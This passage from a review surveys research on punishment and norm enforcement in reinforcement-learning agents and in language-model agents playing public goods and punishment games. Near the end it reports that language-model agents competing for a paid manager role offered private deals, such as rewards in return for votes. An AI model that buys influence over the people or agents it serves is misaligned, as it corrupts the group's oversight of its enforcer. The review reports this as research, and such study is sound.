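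Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it now faces, and the maximum is over the actions it could take there. The discount rate γ, which was 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. If an agent's estimate for punishing is 0 and it loses 10 points the first time it punishes, then with α = 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, the estimate falls to −1. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random, which lets it discover what other actions bring.

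Each agent in the experiment had up to three neural networks that computed these estimates, one for choosing a partner, one for playing and one for punishing. At the start of an episode, every agent got a partner, either by its own choice or at random, and the pair played ten rounds. Punishment was decided after each round. With second-party punishment, each player decided whether to punish the other. With third-party punishment, the program drew two agents that had not played in the round, and each decided whether to punish one of the players. Some populations had both kinds. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested all three punishment setups with and without partner choice, and ran each of the six combinations 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

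Every agent also had a public reputation, a score that all the others could see without error. The rewards and reputation points for punishing were:

| | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, first scheme | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Punishing a defector, second scheme | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −3 |

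An agent also gained a point of reputation each time it cooperated and lost one each time it defected. Dasgupta and Musolesi tracked the share of cooperative moves, how often agents punished, how often the punished agent was a defector, which partners agents chose, and the population's total reward.

### Why the agents needed a bonus

The first scheme tests whether a punisher's better reputation can offset the 3 points it loses by attracting more cooperative partners. In all six combinations, no population learned to punish, and every population ended in defection.

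Under the second scheme, cooperation took hold in all six. The change from −3 to +2 is small, but it removes the second-order free-rider problem, because an agent that leaves a defector alone now misses out on 2 points. Punishing takes 10 points from the punisher, and the program gives back 12 if the target was a defector, while the target loses only 3. The punisher's profit is therefore a subsidy from outside, much like the reward for punishers that worked in Nguyen and colleagues' model. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to societies that let an enforcer take the offender's property, but in that case the offender would have to lose at least as much as the enforcer gains.

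Even with the bonus, the agents had to learn from experience whom to punish, and that the same action earned 2 points against one target and lost 10 against another. They also had to learn that cooperating kept them from being fined.

### More cooperation but less reward

Third-party punishment eventually produced somewhat more cooperation than second-party punishment, under which about 10% of agents still defected. Populations with both kinds cooperated most and became cooperative soonest. But total reward was significantly higher with second-party punishment alone, and lowest with both kinds.

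The order in which the agents learned things explains much of this:

| Episode | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 140 | Much of the punishment hits cooperators, and defection stays high | Punishment hits defectors more often, and cooperation rises early |
| About 140 to 350 | Agents learn to punish only defectors | Accuracy starts to fall as defectors become rarer |
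| About 350 | Cooperation rises sharply | Cooperation is already high |
| 412 | Total reward is about to take the lead | Total reward loses its lead |
| From about 475 | Punishment is at the lowest level of any population | Some agents still punish cooperators |

Second-party punishers performed poorly at first but had a long time to learn. An agent gains 2 from punishing a defector and loses 10 from punishing a cooperator, so punishing everybody yields a net gain if more than 10/12 of its targets, or 83%, are defectors. In a population full of defectors, punishing is therefore profitable even before an agent has learned to tell targets apart. By the time cooperation spread, these agents had learned to leave cooperators alone, and they mostly stopped punishing. The remaining defectors therefore faced less punishment too, which is why cooperation levelled off.

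Third parties went through this much faster. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose before some agents had seen enough profitable punishment to learn when to punish. This is plausible but incomplete. A shortage of defectors would explain why some agents never learned to punish them, but not why agents with only cooperators around them kept punishing cooperators despite losing 10 points each time. The punishing network also made a fifth of its decisions at random even late in training, which should produce some antisocial punishment by itself, but the second-party punishers had the same setting. It is also unclear why third parties targeted defectors more accurately at the start.

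The effect of antisocial punishment on the total is easier to calculate. Punishing a cooperator removes 13 points, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while punishing a defector removes a net 1 point because the punisher receives a 12-point bonus. If each of the five agents picks one partner, an episode has 50 games and 100 third-party decisions. If 5% of those decisions punished cooperators, the population would lose 65 points per episode. With both kinds of punishment there are 200 decisions, so the same error rate would remove 130 points. These totals count the bonus as income. Without it, every punishment would remove 13 points, and the populations that kept punishing would have even lower totals.

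### Partners and reputations

In all the populations, agents learned to choose cooperators as partners nearly every time. They did not learn to prefer punishers in general, but under second-party punishment they began to favour agents that had punished defectors at about episode 145. As a result, cooperation was steadier than with random partners and ended slightly higher. With random partners, free riding repeatedly rose after episode 750 until punishment reduced it again. Under third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed the rise of cooperation, apparently because the agents had more to learn at once.

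Reputation was useful for choosing partners but harmful in deciding whether to punish. When the punishing network could see the target's reputation as well as its latest move, defection spread under either kind of punishment. A lifetime score is a poor guide to an agent's latest move. Reputation also could not replace punishment. In a version without punishment or partner choice, every agent ended up defecting, even though agents could see and respond to reputations and past moves.

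The results changed little in populations of up to 30 agents. They depend more on the assumptions that all reputations are accurate and that the program itself determines which punishments receive a bonus.

### Practice on a pointless rule

If some third parties enforced badly for lack of practice, one remedy would be to give them more offences to practise on. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, had already tried this by adding a rule with no purpose. (The journal version came out in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.)

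Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, move around a grid and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. From 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it can hardly work out which one was poisonous.

In a study by Köster and colleagues, agents can fire a beam that takes 20 points from the agent that fires and 35 from the agent it hits. If eating the poisonous berry is taboo, the program marks any agent that eats one with a colour that only the others can see. Whoever then hits the marked agent receives the 35 points that agent loses, for a net gain of 15, but the group still loses 20 points. The study compared populations with no taboo, populations with this taboo, and populations with this taboo and another on a harmless berry.

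Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. When there was a rule, they first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berry. Punishment can't teach an agent to avoid a berry until other agents have learned to punish.

The pointless rule sped up learning. Agents with two taboo berries to avoid ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues argue that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule it broke, so practice on one rule carries over to the other, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. Consistent with this, populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 across 15 populations with only the useful rule, and −0.50, short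 of statistical significance, across the 15 with both rules.

To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers also put single agents in a room that held only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poison.

The group's total reward, however, was higher only in the middle of training. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so a punishment has to prevent more than about seven berries' worth of poisoning (20/3) before the group benefits. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly. It helps only by training agents to enforce rules, and once they know how to enforce the useful rule, they still lose reward by enforcing the pointless one. A designer could presumably drop the pointless rule then, but Köster and colleagues did not test this.

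This game is also easier than most games where enforcers matter, because there are plenty of berries for everyone and an agent that eats the poison harms only itself. The experiment shows that third parties can learn to enforce a rule someone else wrote if they are rewarded for enforcing it, but it provides little evidence about free riders.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents learn which behaviour to punish. Their method, the Classifier Norm Model, uses a public record of who punished whom. As an example, they imagine self-driving cars sharing a database of every time one driver honked at another. The companies would not have to reveal how their cars work or what they are trying to achieve.

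The agents again carry a beam, which they use to "zap" others. Learning then goes as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the program records what the first agent sees and whether it fires. Holding fire counts as approval.
2. All agents receive all of these records. Each one trains its own classifier, a neural network that predicts from the picture whether the group would fire.
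3. An agent that fires gets a bonus α if its classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty β if the classifier puts it lower. Holding fire earns nothing either way. In the main experiments β was twice α.
4. Each agent learns to maximize its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and penalties.
5. After 50 million steps the classifiers stop learning, though the agents go on adjusting their behaviour.

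The classifier learns by reducing the error

L = −(1/M) Σ [z·log Ψ(c) + (1 − z)·log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where M is the number of recorded opportunities, c is what the agent saw, Ψ(c) is the predicted chance of disapproval, and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not.

Agents hold fire far more often than they fire, so a classifier trained on the raw record might never predict disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues averaged the error separately over the cases where agents fired and the cases where they didn't, which gives the two groups equal weight. A well-trained classifier then gives more than a 50% chance of disapproval to any behaviour that attracts more fire than average, even if 97% of the agents who see it hold fire. Suppose two kinds of behaviour are equally common, and that by chance agents fire at one 3% of the time and at the other 1%. The classifier puts the chance of disapproval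 at about 60% for the first and 33% for the second. From then on, every agent earns a bonus for firing at the first.

Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Random firing by untrained agents is enough to start it, which solves the start-up problem that made so many enforcers fail in the evolutionary models. But the effect is no reason to expect that the behaviour the group ends up punishing will be harmful.

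### Berries, apples and a norm that nobody wanted

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games where agents have to do some work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant a patch in another colour. Berries grow faster the more common their colour is, so the group does best with a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, each agent has an incentive to eat and leave the planting or cleaning to others.

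An agent turns the colour of the work it last did, or grey after eating, so the others can recognize free riders. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. If it is zapped again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps. The punisher loses only time by zapping, and agents have a selfish reason to do it, since a frozen rival can't compete for the next berry.

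Over 20 runs of the first game and 10 of the second, the method raised the group's total reward compared with ordinary learners. That total subtracts the harm done by zapping and leaves out the artificial bonuses, so the extra food more than made up for the punishment. The agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, but at different targets. Free riders and agents planting the second most common colour were now more likely to be zapped than agents planting the dominant one, which gave them a reason to switch.

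In some runs the dominant colour was blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group keeps planting it. In a field of either other colour, half the agents get 2 units of reward per berry and half get 1, an average of 1.5. In a blue field they all get 1, a third less. But if each patch grows in proportion to its colour's share, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. By this rough calculation, the blue norm still gives the group more than twice the reward of an even mix, so agents are better off with it than with no norm. This matches Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, except that here the agents also learned the behaviour.

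### Which parts of the method matter

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time, using the cleaning game and ten runs for each version:

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| Classifiers never stop learning | Rises steeply early on, then quickly decays |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they see themselves | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with the full record |
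| Bonus and penalty both set to 0.9 | Slightly lower, but still better than ordinary learners |

The public record therefore helps but is not essential, and stopping the classifiers' training in time matters much more. Vinitsky and colleagues were not sure why, but offer two possible reasons. Agents may learn to cooperate faster than the others learn to stop firing at them, in which case the classifiers learn to punish cooperators. Alternatively, the classifiers may forget that cleaning the wrong kind of pollution is punished, because once agents stop doing it there are no new examples of the punishment, and the behaviour eventually returns.

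The second explanation closely resembles what Galan and Izquierdo found in Axelrod's norms game, where vengefulness drifted downwards while nobody defected. Freezing the classifier prevents such drift, but it also prevents the group from revising its norm. If a group has settled on blue berries by step 50 million, its classifiers will always label blue berries as approved.

These agents learned the content of the rule unaided, but the designers gave them a reason to follow it by rewarding them for agreeing with the group. The designers also made the rule easy to see. The classifier looks at a single picture, so it can learn to label grey agents as violators but not, for example, agents that break a promise. *NormGym* (2026) is a newer test of the same ability, in which a newcomer joins a community and has to infer an unstated rule from how the others behave and whom they publicly sanction.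 Its rules are designed to make an agent less likely to succeed by recalling familiar norms from its training.

### Punishing in proportion, and giving up when it fails

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that punishers profit from punishing. Every sanction in their method leaves the punisher worse off, so they tried to make agents punish only as much as is useful.

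An agent first trains a network to predict which action by another agent would lower its own reward the most, given what it can see and what everyone else is doing. The network assigns a probability to each action open to the other agent, and a term in the training objective keeps it from putting all the probability on one. An action counts as defection if it gets more than an equal share of the probability, which is a fifth when there are five possible actions.

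The severity of the punishment is the probability of the action divided by the probability of the worst action. The target loses the severity times a fine δ, and the punisher loses the severity times a cost c. In a public goods game where agents could also contribute a small part of their money, the severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing a tenth, 0.70 for contributing a fifth and 0 for contributing everything.

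How likely an agent is to punish depends on whether punishing has worked. The method divides time into windows and counts how many past windows failed to bring the other agent's defections down. In window m, counting from zero, the probability is

p = 1 − (number of failed windows)/(m − 1)

A window doesn't count as a failure if defection is already very rare, since punishment may be what keeps it rare.

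For the public goods game, Tang and colleagues derive how large the fine has to be to deter withholding. With five agents that have 1 unit each and a pot multiplied by 3, any fine above 0.1 should be enough, as in Feng and colleagues' model. The learners needed a larger fine, and all of them cooperated when it was 0.3 or higher, even if punishing cost as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, cooperation failed once punishing cost more than 0.4.

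The derivation assumes that the other four agents punish, and in this method they have no choice. Formulas set when and how hard an agent punishes, and the agent learns only how to act in the rest of the game. An agent therefore can't become a second-order free rider, and Tang and colleagues don't need to reward agents for punishing.

### How much the adaptive method gained

Tang and colleagues tested the method against seven other learning methods in four grid games, five times each. In the Coin Game, each of two agents earns a point for every coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. In the snowdrift game, an agent loses 4 points for clearing a pile of snow, which gives 6 to all four agents. In the stag hunt, catching a stag takes at least two hunters and gives 10 points to share, while a hare gives 1 point. In the foraging game, some of the twelve agents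 can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries from 3 points to 1. In all four games, punishing took as many points from the punisher as from the target.

Agents using their method learned to cooperate fastest, or were the only ones to do so. D3C, which has agents mix their rewards with those of others, came closest in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game, but did worse than ordinary independent learners in the foraging game. With most of the other methods, agents kept free riding or taking each other's coins. In a norm-classifier method of the same kind as Vinitsky and colleagues', each agent follows the group's judgement, but the Coin Game has only two agents. Both ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus and never learned to collect coins.

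Tang and colleagues also tested which part of their own method was responsible, by replacing the trained network with an untrained one or by fixing the probability of punishment at 1. The groups' total rewards were:

| Game | Full method | Untrained network | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
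| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Knowing what to punish accounts for nearly all of the gain. In the snowdrift game, each cleared pile adds 20 points to the total, so the full method corresponds to about six cleared piles and the untrained network to fewer than two. The zero in the Coin Game is what two agents would average if they took coins of both colours equally often. Adapting the probability of punishment added less than 0.2% in every game. When all agents use the method, they soon stop defecting, so the probability of punishment then hardly matters.

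These totals leave out the fines and the reward that punishers gave up to impose them. This probably makes little difference at the end of training, when agents rarely punish, but it means the totals don't show what the group lost earlier. The comparison is also less complete than that of Vinitsky and colleagues, who subtracted the harm done by punishment.

The agents in this method are second-party punishers, because the network only learns what lowers the punisher's own reward. It also doesn't distinguish breaking a rule from competing, so a seller with such a network would presumably treat a rival's price cut as a serious defection.

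Adapting the probability of punishment saves punishers points against opponents that never change. In tests against agents programmed always to defect, the adaptive punishers gradually gave up, while those with a fixed probability went on punishing at full strength. A persistent defector can therefore outlast adaptive punishers. Tang and colleagues treat the first windows as successes by default, so against constant defection the probability p stays at 1 for three windows and then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the five-agent public goods game with their fine of 0.7, four punishers deter an agent only while 4 × 0.7 × p is more than the 0.4 it gains by withholding, so p must be above 1/7. It falls below that from the tenth window on. If the other four went on contributing, a defector that held out would have recovered all its earlier fines after about 45 windows. Punishers that never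 gave up would keep defection unprofitable, but each would lose 0.7 points a round for as long as the defector continued.

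## Language-model agents that may pay to punish

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent can read a game's rules, including the effect and cost of punishing, so researchers can test whether it will pay to punish without training it first. Most of these tests have used public goods games, and the results differ widely.

### Groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment in which Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between two kinds of group. Seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round an agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without, and then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 before the members share it equally. Members of the sanctioning group then receive another 20 tokens, which they can spend on each other or keep.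 A token spent on a reward gives the target one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three. (Agents in the other group evidently get 20 extra tokens too, since their payoffs would otherwise be lower than reported. Joining the sanctioning group is therefore not profitable in itself.)

In an example from the paper, one of the sanctioning group's two members contributes 15 tokens and the other 5, so the pot grows from 20 to 32 and each gets 16. The first member also kept 5 tokens, so it has 21. It then spends one of its 20 sanctioning tokens and receives a one-token reward, which adds 20 to its total, and it ends the round with 41. If it used that token to punish its partner instead, the partner would still end ahead, with 47.

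Each agent can spend less on enforcement in a full group. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens from a group of seven gains 20 − 20 × 1.6/7, or about 15.4 tokens. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18.

| | Contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
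| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more than they rewarded, but three of the four ordinary models cooperated using almost nothing but rewards. GPT-4o agents contributed about two thirds of their tokens with practically no punishment. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less. Agents running o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions and ended up contributing nothing, often on the textbook grounds that this maximized their own payoff.

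Llama agents' payoffs suggest that they gave each other nearly their whole sanctioning budget as rewards. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token of punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without any punishment, Llama agents would have averaged 40 + 0.6 × 18.7, or 51.2 tokens per round, but they averaged 46.8. The gap corresponds to about one token of punishment per agent per round, which implies about 18 tokens of rewards at their punishment-to-reward ratio of 0.06. This small amount of punishment still left them poorer than GPT-4o agents, who contributed five tokens less.

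The experiment can't show whether the threat of punishment kept contributions up, because agents chose their own group and may have differed in other ways. The program gave agents new labels every round, so an enforcer could not check whether the agent it had fined improved. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran in early 2025, so the gap between reasoning and ordinary models may not hold for current systems.

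### When adding punishment lowers contributions

A more direct test is to run the same game with and without punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The study is newer, but the models also date from 2024. Four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each agent. In the version with punishment, each agent then sees what the others gave and can assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Each point takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

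| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | No clear pattern |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

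In people, the option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3 to 15. Part of the difference between people and Qwen agents is that people give less and less when they cannot punish, while the agents' contributions stayed level or rose, so punishment had no decline to prevent. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B agents gave only 8 tokens without punishment, which left ample room to rise, and their contributions still didn't rise when they could punish, even though they aimed their punishment at low contributors.

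Agents at three model sizes practised antisocial punishment. Among 1.5B agents, each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment received, which gives agents a reason to contribute less.

Punished agents hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo attributes this to a lack of retaliatory reasoning, but a simpler explanation may be that the agents weren't told they had been punished. The prompt that asks an agent whom to punish lists the current round's contributions but no earlier punishment, and the contribution prompts that Teo prints give only past contributions and earnings. An agent may therefore have noticed a fine only as unexpectedly low earnings, which would make it hard for fines to deter anyone.

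Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" itself put agents off, by calling the same sanction a deduction, a fee or simply points. The final contributions were:

| Name of the sanction | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 11.08 | 12.57 | 10.70 | 7.98 |
| Deduction | 10.79 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Fee | 9.78 | 16.03 | 7.73 | 5.49 |
| Points | 9.34 | 13.07 | 5.92 | 5.87 |

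The harsher word did not consistently lower contributions, which were highest under it at three of the four model sizes. Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's economic cost rather than its name. But that cost was the same under all four names, so it can't explain why 14B agents gave almost five tokens more under one name than under another. The main comparison matches the "deduction" row. With "fee" instead, the 7B model's drop of 2 tokens would have been a rise of about half a token, and with "points" the 14B model's drop would have tripled. Because the result depends so much on the sanction's name, it is weak evidence about punishment in general.

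Other models have shown the same decline, though. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison. Models that punished more had steeper falls in contributions (a correlation of −0.84), and the only two whose contributions held steady never punished. The correlation alone doesn't establish that punishment caused the falls, since falling contributions also give agents more to punish.

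*Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents punished in every run and that final contributions were always higher than without punishment. After the initial punishment, groups maintained the higher contributions without further punishment.

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four different models exchange one-word messages in a game with punishment. The messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but the average payoff fell by 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. When they multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, messages brought contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. With four players, though, that multiplier gives contributors back a full token for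 each one they put in, so an agent no longer gains by withholding.

### Punishing for a stranger

The punishers in these games all share the pot, so the free riding they punish also hurts them. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, made GPT-4o a third party. It watched a player who could have shared $10 keep all of it, and could then pay $2 to take $6 from that player. When its prompt described no personality, it punished every time. When Cross and colleagues gave the agents different personalities, some did not punish. Agents also punished less often if their next partner would not find out, although a substantial share still punished.

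GPT-4o almost never punished in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where the GPT-4o agents had no free riders among them and could use rewards instead. This is compatible with the result of Cross and colleagues, because the agent in their experiment faced an obvious offence and could only punish or do nothing. A low rate of punishment may therefore mean that a group has few offenders, rather than that its members are unwilling to punish.

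*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents running four models with 1,017 people. Each participant saw one player split 30 points with another, and could wipe out the divider's earnings at a price of 0 to 9 of its own 10 points. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as the price rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, and the price generally affected them less. Asking agents to rate their emotions before deciding made them punish more.

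Enforcers like these would be good at catching small violations because they do not wait for a serious one. But an agent that gives up most of its payoff over a single point may destroy more value than it protects, especially if it has misjudged who broke the rule. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave more weight than the others to the payoff they would lose by punishing.

### Strategies written into the prompt

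Some researchers tell the agents when to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, rebuilt Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment this way with Llama-3-70B. Eight agents dine in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal is cooperation, and ordering the premium meal is defection, because the others pay for most of it. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four strategies:

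- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes defectors.
- A moralist also punishes agents that fail to punish.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and cooperates from then on.

After each meal, an agent may copy the strategy of another that has done better, using the same imitation formula as Booker and colleagues.

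Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each of two starting mixes of strategies under three settings for the fine, with ten meals per run. When the prompt left the size of the fine to the model, reluctant cooperators took over, in one mix by the second meal. When the fine was three or six times what the punisher paid, reluctant cooperators disappeared and only punishers and moralists remained. Moralists took over completely in two of these four runs, one at each size of fine. This was probably chance, since the two strategies earn the same once nobody defects.

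The agents always ordered the meal their strategy required and punished reliably, so the runs show that Llama can carry out an enforcer strategy. They also show that a large enough fine makes the strategy worth copying. The runs did not test whether a model would choose to enforce, because the prompt specified the strategy. Six short runs with eight agents also provide little evidence about whether easy-going cooperators would later spread by drift, as second-order free riders do in the older models.

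In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) examined what rules agents write for themselves. They used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in a six-player public goods game and two other environments. In some runs, the agents proposed and voted on rules every ten turns. In others, they had to follow rules that an automated search had evolved in advance. For the public goods game, the search produced rules requiring agents to contribute all ten tokens and to spend one token on punishing anyone who gave less.

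None of the 30 self-governing runs produced a rule that members should pay to punish one another, the arrangement in which the second-order free-rider problem arises. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. This is slightly too strong, since their own list of rules from those runs includes a 5% penalty for low contributions.

The evolved rules produced higher contributions than the agents' own rules. But when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the pot's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, each contributed token lost a quarter of its value, and the evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who refused. On a score that combines productivity, survival and free riding, groups under these rules fell from best to worst, below even groups with no rules. Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can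 stabilize almost any behaviour applies here too, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of punishment from the effect of the order to contribute.

### Punishment, imitation and a shared lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* has ten agents fish a lake where the stock regrows. Each agent decides how hard to fish, may punish one other agent, and votes on a common policy. Agents also see how well others have done and can imitate them. They get no formula linking fishing to payoffs, so they have to work out the consequences from what happens.

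When punishment stopped after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner. But this test used simple rule-based agents, and according to its list of settings, punishers lost nothing by punishing, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

With language models, the study tested groups without imitation, voting or both, but never without punishment. Groups with neither imitation nor voting lasted an average of 16.2 rounds before the stock collapsed or an agent starved, compared with 17.6 for groups with imitation alone and 27.1 for groups with voting alone. A shared rule therefore seems to help more than copying successful neighbours, who may be successful because they overfish. These experiments don't show whether the agents also needed punishment to keep to the rule.

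### Managers who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, and only one of them, the manager, can punish. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed. Each round it can spend up to ten tokens on punishment and ten on rewards. Each token takes three from the target's payoff or adds three to it, and whatever the manager spends comes out of its own payoff. Depending on the version, the manager keeps the job for the whole game, the job rotates, or the group holds an election every five rounds.

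Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time on their own and 100% of the time under a manager, where cooperating means contributing anything at all. However, only the groups with managers could talk. In a separate test, talking without a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus reached 62% with talking alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from communication, although Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement.

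Mixed groups could talk in both versions, so they allow a fairer comparison. With an elected manager, all six combinations of five models cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the five combinations that included Qwen fell to between 80% and 90%, while the one without Qwen stayed at 99.5%. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. Managers seem to have prevented this decline, though the runs without them had only two trials per combination.

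Language-model enforcers may have sustained cooperation without punishing much. Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running one model in charge of four workers running another. The workers cooperated between 91% and 100% of the time, and the results show no punishments or rewards. If that record is complete, either the possibility of punishment was enough to sustain cooperation or the workers would have cooperated anyway. Repeating the experiment with a manager who could talk but not punish would distinguish these explanations.

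Elections did little to control the enforcer. Groups running a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. When the manager's job was unpaid, only agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen offered private deals to get it, such as rewards in return for votes. When it came with a salary of five tokens per round, agents running five of the six models did, all except GPT-4o. Only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace went through, which limits the corruption but hardly makes the enforcer more trustworthy.

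### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in who decides to punish and in where the punisher's tokens come from:

| | Prompt says whom to punish | Source of the punisher's tokens | Same game run without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | Separate budget, agents keep what is left | No |
| Teo | No | Agent's own tokens | Yes |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Yes | Agent's own payoff | No |
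| Niranjani and colleagues, evolved rules | Yes | Agent's own tokens | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues | No | Separate budget, deducted from the manager's payoff | Yes, but partly with less communication |

Instructions make the largest difference. An agent whose prompt orders it to punish can become a second-order free rider only by disobeying, so punishment looks more dependable in experiments that use such prompts than it would if agents had a choice.

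The type of model also matters, but its effect isn't consistent. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reasoning models gave more weight to the price of punishing, which should make them punish less. In the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, most reasoning models had a higher ratio of punishment to reward than Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did. But they also had more free riders to punish, so the higher ratio doesn't show that they were more willing to punish. The smaller models in Teo's study often could not pick the right target.

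If an agent only maximizes its payoff and can keep unspent tokens, a separate budget for sanctions should make no difference to it, because a token of punishment costs it one token either way. A language model may still treat a sanctioning budget as money meant for sanctions, and Llama gave nearly all of its budget away as rewards, which fits that reading. Agents that pay out of their ordinary earnings, as Teo's did and as traders do in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), have no separate budget to suggest that they should spend it on sanctions. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving the same model the same game twice and changing only the source of the tokens, which none of these experiments did.

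## Eight ways to enforce deals in a market of language-model agents

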